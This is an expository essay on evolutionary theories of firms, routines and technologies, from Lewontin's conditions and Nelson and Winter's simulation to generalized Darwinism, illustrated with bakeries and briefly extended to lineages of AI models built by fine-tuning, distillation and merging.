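# Firms, routines and technologies as evolving populations, and what they suggest about AI models

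## What it takes for a population of made things to evolve

Evolutionary theories of business and technology explain changes in firms, their working habits and their products by a process like the one Charles Darwin proposed for species. Economists and historians of technology have argued over such theories since the 1950s, but Darwin himself had already applied natural selection outside biology. In *The Descent of Man* he wrote that words and grammatical forms struggle for life within each language. He meant this literally, and regarded the survival of the favoured words as natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out that explanations of this kind need offspring to resemble their parents, whatever the cause of the resemblance, which can be teaching as well as genes.

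Much of what one person teaches another in a business is a routine, a regular, repeated way an organisation does something, carried by several people and their tools. One example is a bakery's way of making bread. Bakeries are simple enough to show what the theory requires.

### Three conditions and a hundred bakeries

The usual statement of the requirements comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. His 1980 version, quoted in the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), requires that members of a population vary in their traits; that this variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals; and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. In 1970 Lewontin had required fitness itself, the tendency to leave offspring, to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith shows that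 this is too strict. If tall parents have more children than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if everyone in it has the same number of children.

In a hypothetical population of 100 bakeries, half let their dough rise overnight and half let it rise for two hours, which provides variation. Anyone who opens a new bakery has worked in an old one and uses its method, which provides heredity. Overnight bread sells better, so over ten years each overnight bakery trains the founders of two new shops, while each quick bakery trains the founder of one. The old owners then retire and close their shops. Of the 150 bakeries that remain, 100 use the overnight method, so its share has risen from 50% to 67% without any baker changing method.

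That is selection, in which a population changes because its members' traits lead some to survive, grow or give rise to more copies than others. The overnight share could also have risen because the quick bakers noticed the queues next door and switched. This is called within-lineage change, in which members alter themselves, or somebody alters them, while their shares of the population stay the same. Someone who counted overnight bakeries at the start and at the end could not tell which had happened.

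Heredity need not be exact. Godfrey-Smith stresses that copies only have to resemble what they came from more than they resemble the rest of the population. But errors slow the spread of a better-selling method and limit how far it goes, as the bakeries show. Suppose one founder in five adopts the other method by mistake. After the first ten years, the overnight share is 60% instead of 67%. If founders keep making mistakes at that rate, the share levels off at about 69%, where the mistakes cancel the gains from higher sales. With perfect copying, it would climb towards 100%. If founders choose a method by tossing a coin, the share stays at 50%, however much better overnight bread sells.

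How fast individuals reproduce matters as well as how many offspring they have. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of individual that reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every second day. Every individual has two offspring, but the fast type doubles daily while the slow one grows by a factor of about 1.41. Likewise, bakeries that train two successors in one year will multiply faster than bakeries that take two years. Godfrey-Smith therefore includes rates in his summary of evolution by natural selection, which he describes as change due to variation among the members of a population, where the variation causes different rates of reproduction and passes to offspring.

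The word "causes" excludes luck. Suppose a new bypass takes the traffic away from a dozen bakeries, most of which happen to use the quick method, and they close before training anyone. The overnight share rises, but not because of the overnight method. This is drift, change that comes from chance in what gets copied. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the biologist Giorgio Gilestro (2026) gives the example of rare surnames, which vanish from small villages though nothing selects against them. A trait can also spread because it is copied along with a useful one. If the overnight bakeries all happen to have green awnings, and the founders of new bakeries copy those too, green awnings will spread without increasing sales. Godfrey-Smith's test for both cases is whether differences in the trait were partly responsible for the differences in reproduction. He admits that a yes-or-no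 test looks crude beside the mathematics of drift. He keeps it because the obvious refinement, measuring how far results depart from what one would expect, fails when an expected result comes about by accident. His test is hard to apply to industries, because the spread of a practice is much easier to document than its cause.

If a recession shuts forty quick bakeries and no new ones open, the overnight share also rises. The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen (2011), in *Underqualified*, call this subset selection, as distinct from successor selection, in which the survivors also give rise to new members. An industry shakeout with no new entrants only removes variety. Repeated rounds of copying add some, through mistakes and new combinations of old methods, and Hodgson and Knudsen hold that Darwinian evolution proper happens in these repeated rounds. Godfrey-Smith draws the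 line in about the same place, though he regards it as a decision about how widely to use a term in a grey area.

### Conditions that come in degrees

Lewontin's conditions are minimal and easy to meet. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies them to legal systems and car designs as well as to AI agents. Car designs meet them because cars differ in their engines and bodies, manufacturers work from earlier blueprints, and reliable or economical designs sell more. In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich grant that AI systems may meet the conditions, but object that this shows very little, because one population can be far more Darwinian than another.

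They take that idea from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, which replaces the checklist with a set of scales. According to the philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the book's list, which is openly incomplete, covers how faithfully traits are inherited, how much variation there is, how strongly members compete, how much a member's success depends on its own character, and how continuous the "fitness landscape" is. The landscape is more continuous when small changes in a trait make small differences to success.

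The bakeries with muddled founders score low on fidelity. When fidelity is extremely low, so much changes between generations that selection cannot build on anything, which biologists call error catastrophe. Dependence on a member's own character is low when a bakery thrives because a railway station opened across the street, or when lightning kills an animal. Continuity is higher for bread recipes than for computer programs. A little more salt makes slightly different bread, so a baker can improve a recipe by small steps, but a program may not run at all if one character is deleted. When most small changes ruin a good design, few similar designs are almost as good, and a search by small steps gets stuck. Populations that score high on all of these are the paradigm cases and can evolve new and useful structures, while a low score on any one of them makes a case marginal.

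O'Connor questions how such properties can be measured, and the problem is a real one for firms. A new bakery may copy the old shop's recipe card exactly but none of its way with customers, which makes it hard to score the fidelity of heredity for the whole bakery. Godfrey-Smith responds by giving up precision. He scores each scale as high, middling or low, and treats the whole scheme as an aid to thought. O'Connor replies that rough scores can still hide what matters. A fitness landscape that is moderately smooth throughout may have the same average smoothness as one that is half flat and half jagged, yet populations on them will evolve quite differently. She is surely right, so it is more practical to grade particular traits. Researchers could find out how faithfully new bakeries copy the rising time, whereas there is no good answer to whether the bakery trade as a whole is Darwinian.

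### Replicators, interactors and what bakers learn on the job

Much of the literature describes the same process with another pair of terms. The biologist Richard Dawkins called "anything in the universe of which copies are made" a replicator, and he took genes as the model: long-lived in the form of copies, prolific and accurately copied. The philosopher David Hull added the interactor, a thing that meets the environment as a whole and so causes its replicators to multiply more or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) traces both terms. In the example the recipe is the replicator, and the interactor is the shop, which pays rent and wins or loses customers. (Whether selection needs replicators at all is a matter of dispute, since partial resemblance is enough for Lewontin's conditions.)

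Hodgson and Knudsen use bicycles to show why the distinction matters. Historians can trace lineages of bicycle designs, in which each design derives from the one before. But bicycles left together in a shed will not produce more bicycles, however well they are maintained. People carry what passes from one generation of bicycles to the next, in their shared knowledge and in their working relations with one another and with the machines, so Hodgson and Knudsen look for the replicators there.

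People also change the practices they carry. Suppose a baker installs a boiler because she expects steam in the oven to give a better crust. This is directed variation, in which someone introduces a variant because they expect it to do better. If her apprentices then take steam with them to their own shops, that is Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of a trait acquired during a member's existence. The two often go together, and the psychologist Daniel Nettle notes in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020) that Lamarck believed in both. But a trait can also be acquired and inherited without anyone intending it. A faulty thermostat may darken the crust, customers may like it and apprentices may copy it. The Lamarckian label is contested. According to *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution*, it seems to fit human culture so well because learners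 copy a practice as they see someone perform it and can modify it before passing it on.

Godfrey-Smith says that Darwinian evolution can work on directed variation, meaning variants that somebody intended as improvements, but that selection may then explain less of the result. A simulation by Nettle shows how little it may explain. In each of twenty generations, a thousand singers learn their songs from five singers in the generation before. In the first version, learners prefer teachers with simple songs. In the second, they pick teachers at random but forget details and fill the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, they prefer teachers with elaborate songs but still simplify what they hear. Songs become simpler in all three versions, along almost the same curve, though selection drives the change in the first, is absent from the second and favors elaborate songs in the third.

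A simulation like this proves only that such things are possible. But Nettle can also point to experiments in which each participant reproduces a story or a rhythm for exactly one successor, so that selection has nothing to act on. Within a few steps, people turn the material into something more regular, with features of real grammar and real music. We don't know how closely these short laboratory tasks resemble what happens in a firm. Still, I think they show that a product's coming to suit its users better year by year is no evidence of selection until someone has checked how the people who copied it changed it.

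### Where designed things differ from organisms

Boudry and Friederich rank foresight first among the differences between made things and organisms. Engineers partly understand their systems and can predict roughly what a change will do, so technologies often change through large leaps and wholesale replacements, while organisms mostly change through small modifications. Designers can also take features from other lineages instead of inheriting them from an ancestor, which is called horizontal transfer. Companies take ideas from competitors, and a bakery may get its oven from a pizzeria. Bacteria do a great deal of this too, so it doesn't cleanly separate made things from living ones. But the more it mixes lines of descent, the harder it is to credit a success to one lineage.

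It can be hard to tell what a made thing's parents are. A child always has two biological parents, but an idea or a tool may have one source on one occasion and a dozen on the next, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher William Wimsatt. It may also have no source that it was copied from. If a guest eats a slice of Victoria sponge and then bakes one at home from a recipe she has known for years, the first cake prompted the second, but the second is not a copy of it. Influence may also run both ways, as when two colleagues pass a draft back and forth until it is finished, and neither is the other's ancestor or descendant. Nettle follows Godfrey-Smith in holding that a thing with too many parents has, for the purposes of the theory, no parents, because nobody can then count offspring.

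Wimsatt adds that made things have no fixed counterpart to the genome. A potter may make a mistake in her plan or in her hand movements, or the finished pot may have an accidental bulge. The next potter might copy any of the three, depending on what he was looking at.

### The same vocabulary for AI models

AI models are also made things, and developers derive many of them from other models. A base model is a trained model from which developers derive others. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further. In distillation, they train one model on the outputs of another. In model merging, they combine the weights (the numbers set by training) of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. The public repository Hugging Face had more than three million models by 2026, and according to Gilestro, most models in such repositories are fine-tunes, distillations or merges of a few originals.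 *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses "Darwinian" for selection among existing variants of a model or agent and "Lamarckian" for learned improvements that later ones inherit.

### Where the positions part

Few people deny that firms and technologies vary, that people copy them and that some do better than others. The disagreement is about how much follows from this. Do routines survive copying well enough for selection to build on them? Do industries improve because better firms displace worse ones, or because the same firms learn? Do technologies descend in branching lines that a historian can reconstruct, or do they borrow so much from one another that the lines merge? If designers can partly foresee what will work, how much does selection contribute? Critics of evolutionary theories of culture in general also ask what calling the overnight loaf "fitter" adds once someone has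 explained why customers preferred it.

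## Nelson and Winter's theory of firms as carriers of routines

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected to the textbook practice of explaining what firms do by assuming that they choose the most profitable option. He argued that firms usually cannot know which option that is. For example, a bakery owner deciding whether to open a second shop faces a range of possible results from each choice, and the ranges overlap, so she cannot follow the instruction to choose the most profitable one. Alchian proposed to start from results instead, since firms that make a profit stay in business, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and those that make losses disappear.

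He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road has petrol can predict where there will still be traffic later, even though no traveller planned his route. The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Even if every employer truthfully tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce, the average firm will come to use less labour per machine through selection alone, because firms that already used little labour have lower costs and are more likely to survive.

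Alchian argued that luck plays a large part in which firms survive. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its scores are first level again, and after ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Likewise, a firm's hundred years in business prove nothing about its merits unless we know how many firms started. Alchian then added purposeful behavior to his account. People copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup, and their copying errors sometimes turn out to be improvements. He treated imitation, innovation and positive profits as the counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

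Alchian claimed only that the better of the existing firms survive, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that natural selection helps to justify treating firms as if they maximised profit. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary logics of strategy and organization rightly calls Alchian's version much milder. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both now use Alchian's paper to support their views.

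### What has to persist

Edith Penrose objected in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that firms have purposes but no genes. Levallois (2011), in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a Bad Thing"?*, found that she also suspected such analogies of a conservative bias like that of social Darwinism. Her point about purposes is a limited objection to Alchian's argument, because he never denied that people have purposes, only that they can foresee what will work. The lack of genes is a bigger problem, because imitation explains how a practice gets from one firm to another but not why a firm that did well this year should act the same way next year.

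Sidney Winter took up this problem in his Yale dissertation, published as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). Selection among firms works only if something in them persists. If every bakery tossed a coin each January to choose between two ways of making dough, the bakeries that had grown the year before would be no more likely than the others to use the better one. Winter built simple models of an evolving industry to test Friedman's argument. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he reports that Friedman's conclusion depended on several unstated assumptions.

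To identify what persists in a firm, Winter turned to researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who had watched how companies make decisions. They found that large firms mostly set prices and output by standard procedures, without working out the best choice each time. But they did not ask what happens when many such firms compete. Winter had a theory of competition, but he had chosen its rules for firms largely for mathematical convenience. In *Toward a Neo-Schumpeterian Theory of the Firm* (1968), he counted "existing patterns of routine activity" among the things that make a firm a significant entity. He was then working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, alongside the economist Richard Nelson, and their conversations there led to *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982).

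### Memory, truce and target

In Nelson and Winter's theory, routines have three functions. The first is to serve as the organisation's memory. In a bakery, one baker can tell by touch when the dough is ready, another knows which corner of the oven is cold, and each takes cues from what the other has just done. No one knows the whole process, and the bakery keeps the knowledge by using it. A manual cannot replace this. Winter calls the written version a "nominal routine" and uses "routine" alone for the pattern that people actually repeat, which may be much messier. He also points to a 1994 experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan, which linked the practised skills of individuals to the coordinated behaviour of pairs. They concluded that routines reside in procedural memory, the kind that holds skills such as riding a bicycle.

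Some scholars reject the idea that an organisation can have a memory of its own. In 2005 Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss argued that theorists who write about routines attribute to organisations what they should explain through individuals. Winter answers that the 1982 book already included individuals, and described them as people with habits and skills rather than as the tireless calculators of standard theory. That seems a fair reply, although he concedes that the book offered only a sketch.

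A routine is also a truce. Managers and staff, and different groups of staff, want different things, and the usual way of working is one they have stopped fighting over. If the bakery's owner moves the early shift forward by half an hour, she may reopen a quarrel over pay. So people may defend a routine that everyone knows is inefficient, which helps to explain why routines persist.

Finally, a routine is a target. Managers try to keep today's work in line with it. When the firm opens a second site, the first serves as a template that staff can inspect and consult. A rival who wants to copy the routine has the same target but sees only the product and whatever else leaks out, and must fill the gaps by guesswork. (How well firms manage even with full access is a question for field studies.)

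### One period of the simulation

The book's simulation of economic growth contains a much simpler version of all this. Nelson, Winter and Schuette (1976) first published the simulation six years before the book, in *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model*. Every firm makes the same good. Each firm has a stock of machines and a technique, which determines how much labour and machinery it needs per unit of output. Nelson (1995) sets out the steps of one period in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, and they are easiest to follow with invented numbers.

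Firms first produce with the technique they have. For example, firms A and B each own 100 machines, which cost $10,000 apiece and make 1,000 units each. A's technique takes 500 hours of labour per machine and B's takes 580. The market then sets prices. If the good sells for $12 and labour costs $20 an hour, A earns a profit of $2,000 per machine, a return of 20%, while B earns $400, or 4%. Next, profits determine investment. If each firm spends all its profit on new machines and five of its old ones wear out, A grows to 115 machines and B shrinks to 99.

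Next, firms whose return has fallen below a threshold, say 12%, search for a new technique. Windrum (2004), in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models*, singles out this threshold as one of the model's most notable features because it makes firms settle for what is good enough. So A keeps its technique and B searches, either by doing research or by imitating other firms. If B does research, it is most likely to find a technique close to its own, and its chance of finding a given technique falls steadily the more that technique differs from its own. If B imitates, its chance of finding a given technique is proportional to that technique's share of the industry's output. Either way, B adopts what it finds only if it would be more profitable at current wages. If B finds A's technique, it switches, since $2,000 is more than $400. Otherwise it keeps its old technique. The next period then begins.

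Because firms adopt a new technique only if it is more profitable than their current one, their choice of technique depends on wages. Suppose that growing firms hire more people and the wage rises to $22. A's return falls to 10%, so A starts to search and finds a technique that makes only 800 units per machine but needs just 390 hours of labour. A adopts it because it would earn $1,020 per machine, compared with $1,000 from the current technique. At the old wage, A would have rejected it because it would have earned $1,800 per machine, compared with $2,000. A now uses more machinery per hour of labour, although nobody at A has forecast wages or surveyed all possible techniques.

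### What the simulation reproduced

Nelson and Winter wanted their simulation to match the figures that Robert Solow used in 1957 to study American growth from 1909 to 1949. Solow's theory, the standard one, treats growth as a moving equilibrium in which firms always make the best choice. According to Windrum, the simulation could account for the broad course of output, capital, labour and wages in the first half of the twentieth century. Nelson lists the patterns as rising output per worker, more capital per worker, rising real wages and a roughly constant return on capital. The return stays steady because high profits set off investment, which pushes up wages and brings profits down again.

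This was an achievement, since many economists doubted that a theory without optimising firms could produce orderly growth. But it is weak evidence that the theory is true. Windrum objects that standard growth models match the same figures, and that early simulations of this kind rarely came with systematic tests of whether the results survive a change in the assumptions. Nelson agrees that standard models match the figures, and says any credible theory of growth should. But he thinks standard theory has trouble explaining why firms in the same industry go on using techniques of unequal quality and earning unequal profits, as they do both in the simulation and in reality.

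### The replicator equation

In the simulation, A gains on B because it reinvests more. Later models often state this process directly, with an equation that the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher devised for natural selection. Windrum regards it as implicit in the 1982 model. It gives the rate at which the share *x* of firm *i* changes:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

Here *f*ᵢ is the firm's fitness, meaning its growth rate, and *f̄* is the industry average, weighted by share. Firms that grow faster than average gain share from those that grow more slowly. In the equivalent rule for discrete time, a firm's new share is its old share multiplied by its growth factor and divided by the average growth factor.

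Suppose two firms each start with half the market, and one grows by a factor of 1.10 each period while the other stays the same size (a factor of 1.00). The average growth factor is 1.05, so after one period the growing firm has 0.50 × 1.10 / 1.05, or 52.4%, of the market. After ten periods it is 2.59 times its original size and holds 2.59/3.59, or about 72%. After fifty it holds 99%.

The industry's own growth rate rises from 5% to 7.2% over the first ten periods, though neither firm has improved. By the fiftieth period it is 9.9% and can rise little further, because this increase depends on differences between firms, which sorting reduces. Models by Stanley Metcalfe and others, which Nelson reviews, show the same effect for technologies. Shifting production towards better technologies raises productivity most when the ones firms use are still very unequal.

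If the slower firm copies the better one's routine after five periods, both grow by 10% from then on. The better firm's share stops rising at 62%, but its routine now accounts for all of the output, having spread partly through growth and partly through copying. Someone who counted firms rather than routines would conclude that selection had stalled halfway and that a firm had then changed itself. So anyone estimating how much selection contributes has to specify whether they are counting firms or routines.

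The equation also has no source of new variants, so modellers have to add research or new entrants separately. Windrum points out that the fittest is sure to win only if fitness stays fixed. When a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, an inferior one with an early lead can take over the market.

### Genes, and a Lamarckian theory

Nelson and Winter meant the comparison between routines and genes seriously, but as a claim about what routines do in their theory. They were willing to borrow from biology where it helped and drop whatever did not fit. Nelson describes routines as analytically similar to genes and firms as similar to organisms, then lists what he calls profound differences. Firms have no natural lifespan or size, so counting the firms that use a routine is not enough to measure its spread. Firms can also change their routines, and have procedures for doing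 so, whereas organisms cannot change their genes.

For that reason the 1982 book describes its theory as "unabashedly Lamarckian". The phrase covers both the inheritance of acquired traits and the tendency of new variants to appear when times are bad. Both features are in the simulation, where a firm searches when its profits disappoint and carries whatever it adopts into the next period. Hodgson and Knudsen, in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, argue that the label does not apply easily to social evolution. The mechanism matters more here than the label. It partly answers Penrose's complaint about purposes, because people in the model do try to improve things, though with very limited knowledge, and competition then acts on what they come up with.

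### Routines that vary with every performance

The simulation treats a technique as a fixed pair of numbers until the firm replaces it. Martha Feldman and Brian Pentland challenged this view of routines as fixed in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (2003). They distinguished the general idea people have of a routine, its "ostensive" aspect, from what particular people do on particular occasions, its "performative" aspect. Everyone in a company may describe hiring as attracting, screening and choosing applicants, yet no two hirings go the same way. People use the general idea to guide what they do and to account for it afterwards, and what they do gradually alters the idea. A routine can therefore change without a crisis, a search or a decision to change it.

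This makes it harder to say what corresponds to the gene. It could be the manual, the shared idea or the pattern of past performances, and these can differ. Winter's choice of the repeated pattern is the most useful for a theory of competition, because customers pay for what the staff do. But it also means that staff copy earlier performances within the firm every day, so the persistence that Winter's argument requires becomes a matter of degree.

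How much this matters depends on whether the variations accumulate. If a bakery's work varies from morning to morning but stays close to the same method, profits still reward that method. But if each morning's change becomes the next morning's starting point, the method may be gone before the shop can use its profits to expand. In the two-firm example, an advantage that lasts ten periods takes the better firm to 72% of the market, but one that wears off after two periods leaves it at 55%.

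Some routines should be more stable than others. Winter quotes the psychologists John Bargh and Tanya Chartrand, who hold that actions become automatic when people repeat them often and under the same conditions. Bakers shape loaves hundreds of times a day, while a small firm may hire twice a year, in different circumstances each time. If Bargh and Chartrand are right, the routine for shaping loaves should resemble a gene more closely than the routine for hiring does.

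## The case for generalized Darwinism

Nelson and Winter compared routines with genes only where the comparison helped. Some later writers go further and argue that variation, inheritance and selection, abstractly defined, govern social as well as biological evolution. This view is called generalized Darwinism. On this view, a change in the bakery trade can be Darwinian in the same sense as a change in a population of finches. *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) is the fullest joint statement of the view. Its six authors were Hodgson, Knudsen, Hull, the sociologist Howard Aldrich, the economic historian Joel Mokyr and the economist Viktor Vanberg.

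### A shared principle, not an analogy

Aldrich and colleagues want Darwin's principles to work as a generalization rather than an analogy. An analogy takes one field as the standard for another. The Phillips Machine, for example, represents the flow of money through an economy with water in transparent tubes, and the analogy fails wherever money does not behave like water. A generalization starts from many different things and gives none of them priority. The laws of motion cover planets, rockets and billiard balls, despite the differences between them. Firms' lack of DNA is therefore a problem for the claim that a firm is like an animal, but not for the claim that both fall under the same abstract principle.

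Advocates of generalized Darwinism also cite Hull, who argued that biology is itself extremely varied. Some plants clone themselves through their roots, bacteria divide, and immune cells multiply inside a single body. Hull held that a principle broad enough to cover all of this also covers social life.

The principles apply to complex population systems, as Hodgson and Knudsen call them in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism* (2006). Their members are similar but not identical. They wear out or die, cannot reach everything they need at once, and can keep solutions to their problems and pass some on. Bakeries fit this description because they use different methods, go bankrupt when they run out of customers, and train people who open other bakeries.

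An explanation of how a population of firms, routines or technologies changes must cover where the differences come from, how useful solutions last, and why some members survive longer or attract more imitators. Hodgson and Knudsen call variation, inheritance and selection necessary principles because they think any such explanation involves all three, whatever terms it uses. Some evolutionary economists prefer to start from self-organization, in which order arises from many people's interactions without anyone planning it. Hodgson and Knudsen agree that this happens, but while it may explain how a row of bakeries formed on one street, it does not explain why that row outlasted the one across town.

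They are just as firm that the principles are not sufficient. Natural selection alone cannot explain why some birds are dull and others brightly coloured. Biologists have to add that dull feathers hide a bird from predators, or that bright ones attract mates. Similarly, selection alone cannot explain why overnight dough won in one town and factory bread in another. An explanation also needs facts about the customers, rents and wages in each town.

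The claim that Darwinian principles necessarily apply to an industry needs little proof once we grant that the industry is a complex population system, because the definition of such a system already includes variety, scarcity and the passing on of solutions. Critics conclude that the claim is empty. Proponents take a bigger risk when they say which things in an economy play which Darwinian roles.

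### What gets copied and what competes

In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) treat both habits and routines as replicators. A habit is one person's acquired disposition to act in a certain way in certain situations, such as a baker's tendency to press the dough with her thumb before she shapes it. A routine is a group's disposition, and it rests on habits that trigger one another, as when one baker opens the oven and another starts to score the loaves. Because both are dispositions, they persist even when people aren't acting on them, so a bakery still has its routine on Sundays when it is closed. Winter, by contrast, used "routine" for the pattern that people actually repeat.

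Hodgson and Knudsen treat the firm as the interactor. Hull had required an interactor to interact with its environment "as a cohesive whole", and they turn this phrase into conditions about survival. If the firm expires, its routines must be almost certain to expire too. The routines must be parts of the firm and deal with the outside world through it. The firm must be likely to survive the end of any replicator or interactor outside it, and vice versa. Finally, the firm's own properties must affect how many successors its routines have.

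A bakery seems to qualify as an interactor, because when it goes bankrupt the staff scatter and the pattern that linked their work ends. Each baker takes personal habits along to the next job, so those habits are not parts of the firm in this sense, and their interactor is the person. The night shift usually does not qualify, because it depends on the bakery around it and would be unlikely to outlive it.

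Takeovers are harder to classify. If a chain buys the bakery, the night shift may carry on inside the new owner, which Hodgson and Knudsen compare to Jonah in the whale. They decide that a takeover does not count as the death of a firm, and they cite research on mergers finding that acquired teams and routines seldom survive intact. This preserves the definition, but it means a firm can count as alive after its routines have gone.

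Aldrich and his five co-authors do not agree on these roles, and they say so plainly in their joint statement. Hull and Mokyr, two of the six, treat ideas as the replicators. The group regards the choice as an open question within the programme, but a researcher who wants to count copies has to settle it first.

### A photocopy, a routine and a recipe

People copy many things, and most copying does not lead to anything more elaborate. Hodgson and Knudsen (2007), in *Information, Complexity and Generative Replication*, wanted to pick out the kind that can. They took their lead from the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines. He argued that below a certain level of complexity such machines can build only simpler ones, while above it they can build machines more complex than themselves. Hodgson and Knudsen use the term "generative replicator" for a thing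 that meets four conditions:

- Causal implication: without the source, this particular copy would not exist.
- Similarity: the copy can itself give rise to copies, its mechanisms resemble those of the source, and errors in them also pass on with some fidelity.
- Information transfer: the copying process gets those mechanisms from the source and not from somewhere else.
- A conditional generative mechanism: the thing is a material entity that responds to signals from its environment by issuing instructions, which guide the development of the interactor.

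DNA meets all four conditions, but a photocopy of a recipe card does not. The photocopy would not exist without the card, and its words come from the card, including any misprints. But the sheet of paper does not respond to anything or guide anything's development, and the photocopier does not copy its own ability to make copies. Hodgson and Knudsen reject birds' nests and animal burrows because they also lack such a mechanism.

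They argue at length that habits are generative replicators, and suggest more briefly that routines qualify too, because routines consist of linked habits. A bakery's routine looks like a good candidate. On a humid morning one baker feels that the dough is slack and uses less water, and a colleague sees this and changes the rising time. If people trained at this bakery open a second one, they bring these responses with them, and a third bakery can learn from the second. If the staff of the second have got used to lighting the oven too early, the staff of the third will probably do the same.

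A bakery's recipe, the obvious candidate for its replicator, does not easily meet the last condition. A recipe card can include an instruction to let the dough rise longer in cold weather, but a baker has to notice the cold. Calling the recipe an idea does not help, because Hodgson and Knudsen insist that a replicator be material and treat ideas as expressions of habits. On their account, a recipe qualifies only in the form of a baker's trained habits. But they also accept that genes cannot build an organism without the cell structures inherited alongside them, so it is not obvious why a recipe card may not rely on a baker in the same way.

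Hodgson and Knudsen's verdict on viruses raises a similar doubt, because the result of their test depends on what they choose as the interactor. Computer viruses fail because they generally damage the programs they infect, which Hodgson and Knudsen take to be their interactors. Biological viruses can also damage their hosts, but they pass because Hodgson and Knudsen choose the protein coat, not the host, as the interactor.

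### The argument over Lamarck

Nelson and Winter described their theory as Lamarckian, and many social scientists use the same word. In *Dismantling Lamarckism*, Hodgson and Knudsen argue that the word is misleading. They define Lamarckism as the inheritance of acquired characters and set aside its popular link with will and effort, which they trace to Georges Cuvier, a hostile critic of Lamarck.

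The case begins with the word "inheritance", which has to mean more than passing something on. In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, Hodgson gives the example of a dog that catches fleas and passes them to another dog. The fleas are acquired and then passed on, yet no biologist would call this Lamarckian. To tell inheritance from infection, we need to separate an organism's instructions from the traits that develop from them or, in more general terms, a replicator from its interactor.

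Hodgson and Knudsen then imagine a planet where Lamarck was right about giraffes. A giraffe stretches for high leaves and its neck grows. Its calf cannot receive the longer neck itself, because it would not fit in the womb. The stretched neck must somehow change the parent's instructions for growth so that they produce more neck growth, and the parent must pass the changed instructions to the calf. If the instructions do not change, the calf inherits only the tendency to grow a long neck that its parent was born with, as giraffes on Earth do.

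Suppose the staff of one bakery start putting steam in the oven, and after some months do it without thinking. Their behaviour has changed their habits, which corresponds to the neck changing the instructions. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that this happens. A rival then watches them and starts using steam too. But the rival copies the behaviour it sees, which would have looked the same that day if the steam had been a one-off experiment. The change in the first bakery's habits plays no part in the copying, so Hodgson and Knudsen call it a "causal cul-de-sac". If the rival gets the written procedure instead, it copies instructions, which are not an acquired trait. And if a bakery only changes its own routine, nothing has passed from one firm to another, so there is no inheritance.

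This argument works for a single visit but is less convincing over a longer period. Hodgson writes that the link from behaviour to habit only preserves the capacity to repeat the behaviour. But repetition gives rivals and apprentices more chances to copy it. If the bakery had tried steam once and forgotten it, a rival who came a month later would have found nothing to imitate. Hodgson calls the Lamarckian label misleading rather than strictly wrong, and the argument doesn't support a much stronger claim.

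Hodgson and Knudsen also argue that even a Lamarckian process would need Darwin's principle of selection to produce adaptation. If organisms passed on everything they acquired, their offspring would inherit injuries and wrinkles as well as improvements. Similarly, an apprentice who copied everything a master baker did would pick up his stoop and his burnt crusts along with his use of steam. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that only selection can explain why improvements are favoured over damage. Darwin himself believed that acquired characters could be inherited, and he saw no conflict between this and selection.

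### People who plan ahead

The objection from human intention is that people foresee and choose, whereas Darwinian evolution is blind. A bakery owner, for example, might reply that she does the filtering herself, because she can recognize a burnt crust.

Hodgson and Knudsen answer that Darwin never denied foresight, and even allowed animals "a little dose" of reason. Plans make a difference, but they also have causes. The owner learned what a good crust is from the people who trained her and the customers who complained, and a full explanation would include how she came to want what she wants. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that foresight can be trusted only where it rests on tested knowledge, so anyone who launches something truly new is guessing. Two owners may be equally sure of their new loaves, yet only one may still be selling hers a year later.

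The economist John Commons had put the objection differently, saying that institutions evolve by artificial selection, as dogs do when a breeder decides which will mate. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that Darwin used breeding to illustrate natural selection, not as an alternative to it. People also make these choices within a larger competition. A chain's head office may decide which shop's routine the others must adopt, but the whole chain may still lose to a competitor.

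These replies show that planning and selection can operate together, but they don't show how much selection explains when planners are good at their jobs. The economist Ulrich Witt has argued that the spread of novelty drives cultural change more than selection does. Aldrich and colleagues treat this as a claim about the relative size of the two terms in George Price's equation, which divides a population's change into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in the members themselves. They say only evidence can settle which part is larger, and their principles would hold either way.

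### Copying errors and complexity

The authors have applied the framework to several subjects, mostly in outline. Aldrich and colleagues note that isolation helps create new languages, as it helps create new species, and suggest looking for a similar effect when firms develop products in separate regions. The most detailed result concerns copying errors. Hodgson lists it among the arguments of *Darwin's Conjecture*, his 2010 book with Knudsen, and they explain the reasoning in their earlier paper on generative replicators.

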